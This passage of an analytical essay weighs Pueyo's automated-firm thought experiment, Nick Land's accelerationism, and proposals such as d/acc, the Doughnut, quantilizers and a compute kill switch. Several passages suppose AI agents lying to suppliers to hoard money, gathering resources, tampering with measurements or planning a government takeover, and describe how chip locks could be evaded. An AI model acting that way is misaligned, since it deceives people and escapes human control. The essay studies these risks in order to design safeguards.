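Bostrom has suggested that in an astronomically rich economy, even a tiny share could make people wealthy. Pueyo replies that this depends on prices. Suppose output rises a thousandfold while a woman's share of it falls to a hundredth of what it was. She then has ten times as much money, but if firms want farmland for their own purposes and bid up the price of food a thousandfold, she can buy only a hundredth as much food as before.

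### How well the assumptions hold

Pueyo assumes nearly perfect technology, which would remove the trade-offs that protect people now. In 1914 Henry Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay, largely because they kept quitting, and a lower wage would have slowed his growth. As long as firms need people's skill and goodwill, selection doesn't always favour the meanest employer. Machines are still a long way from making people unnecessary, even in small businesses. In *AutoVend* (2026), which asks AI agents to manage a network of vending machines, four of the five agents did worse than a simple program with fixed restocking rules.

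The argument about dividends fits the evidence less well. William Lazonick found that 449 large American companies spent 91 percent of their profits on dividends and share buybacks between 2003 and 2012. If firms that kept their earnings reliably displaced the others, paying out so much should have been dangerous. One reason it wasn't is that firms can also grow with other people's money, as Anthropic did by selling shares. Investors buy shares because they expect a return, so a company that promised never to pay them would find it hard to raise more. Pueyo could answer that this holds only while human investors have most of the money, a condition his thought experiment removes.

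He also assumes weak government, and expects owners who contribute nothing to lose out eventually, like parasites on something more capable than they are. But English landlords collected rent for centuries without doing much to earn it, because courts upheld their claims. Shareholders can dismiss directors, and the law will back them. Dividends would disappear only if somebody changed those rules or stopped enforcing them.

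His reasons for expecting that are plausible. Firms can move to countries with lighter requirements, software is much harder to inspect than uranium, and a government that relies on automated firms may not dare to restrain them. The evidence from taxes is mixed. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent in tax, which shows that governments can act together, but they later exempted American companies from much of the scheme.

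The thought experiment therefore doesn't predict what will happen in an economy like today's, but it does show that making AI obedient wouldn't be enough, because obedient machines could work for firms that no longer benefited anyone. It also gives the owners of AI companies a selfish reason to care, since they would lose their income too, a little later than their workers.

### The philosopher who welcomed it

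Nick Land, the British philosopher whom the founders of e/acc credit, described much the same process and approved of it. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) he portrayed capitalism as an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human resources. In a 2014 essay he wrote that the means of production tend to become its ends. Pueyo's firms are roughly an example of this, since they end up making steel in order to make more steel.

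Land also argues that intelligence must lead to this, because a mind devoted to improving itself will beat a mind devoted to anything else. But a machine built to make paperclips would also improve itself for as long as that led to more paperclips. It would fall behind only if its rivals never stopped improving themselves to make anything, and Land would have to explain why it would be good for them to win.

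Pueyo and Land mostly agree about what unrestrained competition does, so the facts alone can't settle their disagreement. Pueyo asks what growth does for people and other creatures that can suffer. Land wrote in 1994 that nothing human would make it out of the near future, and he didn't mean it as a reason to slow down. It's hard to see what harm he would consider large enough to stop for. His early work mixes philosophy with fiction, and perhaps we shouldn't read it as plain assertion. But it comes closer than almost anything else to treating growth as self-justifying.

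### How to tell an inherent tendency from an assigned one

A small change to Vending-Bench would help separate these explanations. Suppose the researchers told the agent only to keep the machine open for a year. Fees of $2 a day come to $730, and the agent starts with $500, so it needs to earn $230. A cautious agent might aim for a balance of $1,000 in case of a bad month. If it lied to suppliers and built up $11,000 anyway, neither the instruction nor ordinary caution would explain it.

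That result could still have two causes. Any capable agent might behave this way, or the model might have learned to in commercial training. To find out, the researchers could give the same instruction to an equally capable model that nobody had rewarded for sales or for keeping users' attention:

| Source of the tendency | Ordinary model, told only to stay open | Model without commercial training, same instruction |
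|---|---|---|
| Any capable agent with a goal | Keeps accumulating | Keeps accumulating |
| Commercial training | Keeps accumulating | Stops early |
| The instruction to maximise | Stops early | Stops early |

The second model would be hard to build because training text is full of advice on getting rich. An easier version of the experiment would use El and Zou's method. Researchers could train one copy of a model on winning sales pitches and another on randomly chosen ones, then put each in charge of a vending machine and see whether the first accumulated more.

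Economic selection acts on whole populations of models and firms, so no test of a single model could detect it. Researchers would have to follow the market for years. They might check whether businesses abandon honest models for ones that earn more, or whether automated firms that pay people less displace those that pay more. A model could stop early in both vending tests and still end up running a company that grows without limit, because its owners had told it to and the firms that gave gentler instructions had gone out of business.

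## What could guide technology instead of speed and growth?

If competition can push firms into endless growth even when they control their machines, criticising growth ideology won't be enough to stop that growth. Critics also need to propose another goal. Some want to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Post-growth economists want to replace growth with a standard of enough for everyone. Others would slow down only AI, while outsiders check the work. For each proposal, we can ask what it aims for, how it would work, what people would have to give up and who could defeat it.

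### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. He doubted that governments could fully enforce a ban on anything with large commercial potential, but he thought they could influence which technologies came first.

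This differs from advancing progress in Ord's sense, which leaves the order of inventions unchanged. Suppose a tool for designing deadly viruses will arrive in 2035 and a reliable defence in 2040, and that each year in between carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 10 percent (1 − 0.98^5). If everything arrives a year early, the gap is still five years and the risk stays the same. If only the defence arrives three years early, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to about 4 percent.

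Governments have done something like this before. The working paper version of *Differential technology development* gives low-emission technologies as a precedent. For example, governments subsidised solar panels for years, and the price fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. In the later version, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the idea could guide public research funding, regulation and philanthropy.

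Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism. He set it out in a 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that the "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic. He wants defences that don't depend on a powerful central authority, because that authority may itself be the danger.

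He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, people carry devices that detect the virus, and about 60 percent of them wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If the filters halve that to 1.5, and careful people pass on only a third as many infections as careless ones, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.9. Because this is below 1, the outbreak dies out even though 40 percent of people took no precautions.

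*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) observes that markets supply safety well when the customer faces an immediate and obvious danger. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, is hard to measure or falls on strangers. A café that doesn't pay to filter its air may lose no customers, even if those customers go on to infect hundreds of people elsewhere.

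Buterin wants better ways of funding public goods, and laws that make people pay for the harm their AI does. He would consider holding users, providers and developers liable, and even the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. Making owners liable would give a hospital, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers. But the threat of a lawsuit can't deter someone who has no money, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Governments would also probably exempt their armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

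### Who can tell which technologies are defensive?

Nielsen found that thoughtful people often call the same technology "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive. These are some of his examples:

| Technology | How it could protect people | How it could endanger them |
|---|---|---|
| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | Its owner can strike first with less fear of retaliation |
| Brain-computer interface | It helps people keep up with AI | Companies or governments could use it to influence thoughts |
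| Vaccine | It prevents disease | An army could protect itself and then spread the disease |
| Geoengineering | It cools the planet | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon |

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, partly because it could help build defences against self-replicating nanobots. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, though he finds it plausible that we will need superintelligence for defence. If experts can disagree this much, an AI company could describe almost any model as defensive.

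Nielsen thinks it is easier to judge whether a technology is defensive when the technology is familiar, and gives flame-retardant building materials as a clear case. But asbestos was one of these materials. Someone who looked only at fires would have called it defensive, yet it has killed many of the people who worked with it.

He recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds regularly reassess each technology. They would also have to consider who gets it first. For example, an AI system that finds software flaws helps hospitals repair them, but it also helps criminals exploit them. If hospitals get the system 60 days before everyone else and 80 percent of them make the repairs in that time, most hospitals are protected, but the other 20 percent are in more danger than before once criminals can use it too.

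### The Doughnut

Post-growth economists would change the aim of the whole economy. O'Neill and colleagues want AI to help provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. They use the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut framework. Its inner ring is a "social foundation" of minimum levels of things such as food, health and political voice. Its outer ring is an "ecological ceiling" of limits on pressures such as climate change and water use. People in the hole lack necessities, while a society beyond the outer ring is damaging the systems it depends on. Billions of people now can't meet their essential needs, and humanity has crossed seven of the nine ecological limits.

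Unlike the Doughnut, GDP combines everything into one total, so more of one thing can make up for less of another. O'Neill and colleagues imagine AI improving health and education while worsening unemployment and inequality, and reducing fertiliser pollution while using more water. GDP might rise, but the Doughnut would still record each failure separately. However, it wouldn't settle which failure to fix first if a data centre that helped doctors diagnose cancer also drained a town's reservoir.

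One of their main policies is a cap on the energy or computing that AI can use. Greater efficiency alone may not reduce energy use, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. If chips become twice as efficient but people do three times as much computing, electricity use rises by half. A cap prevents this and can still allow progress. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubles about every 23 months, while the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every five months. If the energy for training were capped at its current level, training could therefore use about four times as much computing after four years. Without a cap, it would use more than 500 times as much if past growth continued.

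They also want to turn AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. But OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm four years later to raise money for computing and staff. Non-profits can also race one another if each thinks the others are reckless. O'Neill and colleagues suggest as an alternative an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. That could end the race among its member countries, but not their race with a country that refused to join.

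They propose a job guarantee for people who lose their jobs. The government would use the gains from AI to pay for work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support and restoring damaged land. They prefer this to a universal basic income because many people find purpose in work. A million such jobs at $40,000 a year would cost $40 billion a year in wages. But the caps and non-profit ownership would shrink the profits available to tax, so the government might have to raise much of the money in other ways, such as a wealth tax.

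### Poor countries and fixed shares

O'Neill and colleagues propose post-growth for wealthy countries, so they can accept that Burkina Faso should grow. But poor countries sell to rich ones. Bangladesh earns most of its export income from clothing, which it sells mainly to Europe and North America. If people there bought fewer clothes for the sake of the environment, Bangladeshi garment workers would lose their jobs unless other buyers replaced the orders. A worldwide cap on energy or computing would also hurt poor countries if it froze each country's use at today's level.

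Redistributing income is also harder when the economy isn't growing. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 20 percent of its income, and a government wants to raise that to 30 percent over ten years. If total income starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, it reaches about 122. The poorer half then gets about 37 instead of 20, and the richer half gets about 85 instead of 80, so everyone can gain. If total income stays at 100, the richer half has to fall from 80 to 70, and it will probably resist.

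The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in 2005 that people become more tolerant and generous when their living standards rise, though he admitted that the New Deal, which Americans adopted during the Depression, was an exception. Post-growth economists can add that growth doesn't guarantee sharing, since the richer half could keep all the gains. Still, anyone who proposes a static economy has to show how the poor would get their share without growth to soften the loss to the rich.

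### Can an AI system aim for enough?

O'Neill and colleagues also propose "satisficing" as a goal for AI systems, by which they mean meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. They find it harder to imagine disaster from an AI tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" than from one tasked with maximising GDP. The comparison is fair in one respect, because no level of GDP would complete the second task.

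But limited goals don't necessarily limit how many resources an AI gathers, as in the example of the agent with 100 paperclips, and having many thresholds can make the problem worse. The Doughnut has 12 social goals and nine ecological limits. If an AI has a 99 percent chance of meeting each of the 21, and the chances are independent, its chance of meeting them all is 0.99^21, or about 81 percent. To reach 99 percent overall, it would need about 99.95 percent on each. An AI that aimed to be nearly certain of meeting them all would therefore have a reason to gather more resources for each one.

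The ecological ceiling would discourage some of this, since an AI that built thousands of coal power stations would exceed it. However, the ceiling doesn't limit money, computers that run on clean power, or influence over the officials who measure poverty. Political voice is one of the social goals, so silencing everyone should count as a failure, provided the AI can't tamper with the measurements.

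A simpler design would accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success and then stop looking. This removes the reason to keep raising the chance of success beyond that point. But a plan to take over the government might also have a 95 percent chance of success, and the rule would not exclude it.

### Choosing at random from good plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with an AI that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would work as follows:

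1. Start with a range of plans that careful people might choose, and how likely they are to choose each one.
2. Rank the plans by how well they serve the goal.
3. Pick one at random from the best fraction, q.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the most profitable one would crash the market:

| The system picks from | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 0.1 percent |
| The best 10 percent | 1 percent |
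| The best 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Only the best plan | 100 percent |

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original range, so expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if people chose for themselves. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful, which is an advantage over a list of thresholds.

The protection weakens when the system makes many decisions. If each decision carries a 1 percent risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 100 decisions is 63 percent. The protection also weakens when the task is hard. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, the system would have to choose from roughly the best millionth of plans to have a good chance of finding it. The limit on harm would then be a million times the human level. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people can already do fairly well.

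*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing. The guarantee would then depend on how closely the model imitates careful people. If training on sales has made the model less honest, more of the plans it generates will be dishonest. Companies would also be tempted to reduce q, the fraction of top-ranked plans from which the quantilizer chooses. Moving from the best 10 percent of plans to the best 1 percent would make a product more effective but allow ten times as much harm.

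### Slowing AI down

Buterin says the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that good defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away, so speeding up the good technologies may not be enough. If he became convinced that liability wouldn't be enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

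He describes one way to do this, in which every industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received new digital signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could shut down its rivals' chips while keeping its own army's running.

O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the total computing power of the world's Nvidia chips doubled about every ten months between 2019 and 2024. At that rate, a 90 percent cut would return the world to the computing power it had less than three years earlier, and a 99 percent cut to what it had about five and a half years earlier. Either cut would still be disruptive, because many people have come to rely on the newer chips. A hospital that used them to read scans couldn't get an exemption, and neither could an army.

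The switch might also trigger a shutdown by accident. If each of the three bodies had a 0.1 percent chance of failing to sign in a given week, the chance of an unplanned shutdown within a year would be about 14 percent. Any of them could threaten to withhold its signature to get something else it wanted. A country might defeat the scheme by making chips without the lock, and developers might learn to do more with less computing power. Buterin accepts that a pause would be only a stopgap, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what requires a supercomputer today.

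Amodei's shorter waits, with independent experts inside the companies, would cost much less than Buterin's switch, but they would also buy less time.

### How to tell whether the time was well used

Slower development could give researchers time to find and repair faults, hospitals time to secure their computers, and legislators time to write rules. It could also give inventors time to build the defences Buterin wants, so pacing and differential development can support each other. He claims a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. This estimate is surely optimistic, and announcing a pause doesn't make anyone work with wartime urgency.

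People who call for a pause should therefore say in advance what it has to achieve. Suppose outside evaluators hide 50 faults in a model and the company's safety team finds 20. Six months later, the evaluators hide 50 new faults. If the team finds 45, the company has learned something useful. If it finds only 20 again, the delay has achieved little, and the company needs a better method as well as more time. The faults have to be new because the team might remember the old ones. The evaluators should also be able to publish bad results without the company's permission.

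Similar tests could work outside the laboratory. If a model finds a serious flaw in hospital software, evaluators can count how many hospitals have fixed it by the time the company releases the model. They should also count the harms caused by the delay, including patients who went without a treatment.

Advocates of a pause should say what results would persuade them to end it, just as supporters of speed should say what would persuade them to slow down. Otherwise a temporary pause could easily become permanent, as Andreessen fears.

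### Pacing AI while the rest of the economy grows

Degrowth would reduce a rich country's total production to protect the environment, while pacing AI would delay one technology because it might be dangerous. Both proposals face the objection that whoever refuses to slow down will get ahead, but a person can support one without the other. Someone can want the most capable AI to arrive a year later and still want more houses and vaccines. Buterin rejects degrowth because he thinks delaying progress does enormous harm, but he would still consider switching off most of the world's AI chips for a year. A supporter of degrowth might also want AI to advance faster, in the hope that it will reduce waste.

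Pacing AI may also be easier to enforce than pacing growth as a whole. Nielsen points out that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. He thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. Governments that wanted to limit AI could start with a few suppliers like this one. Growth depends on millions of farms, shops and factories, and no company controls anything they all need.

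How much growth we would lose in a pause depends on how much we expect AI to raise growth. If AI would raise annual growth from 2 percent to 3 percent, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 1 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been (1.02/1.03 ≈ 0.99), a small loss compared with the 18 percent from ten years without growth. If AI would raise growth to 30 percent, the same delay would leave the economy about 22 percent smaller for as long as the boom lasted, although people would reach the same income less than a year later than they would have without the delay.

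Someone who expects AI to add a little to growth can easily support both a pause and a growing economy. Those who expect explosive growth have to admit that a pause would be one of the most expensive economic decisions in history, but they may still favour it, because AI that could do nearly all the work in the economy would also be much more dangerous if nobody could control it.
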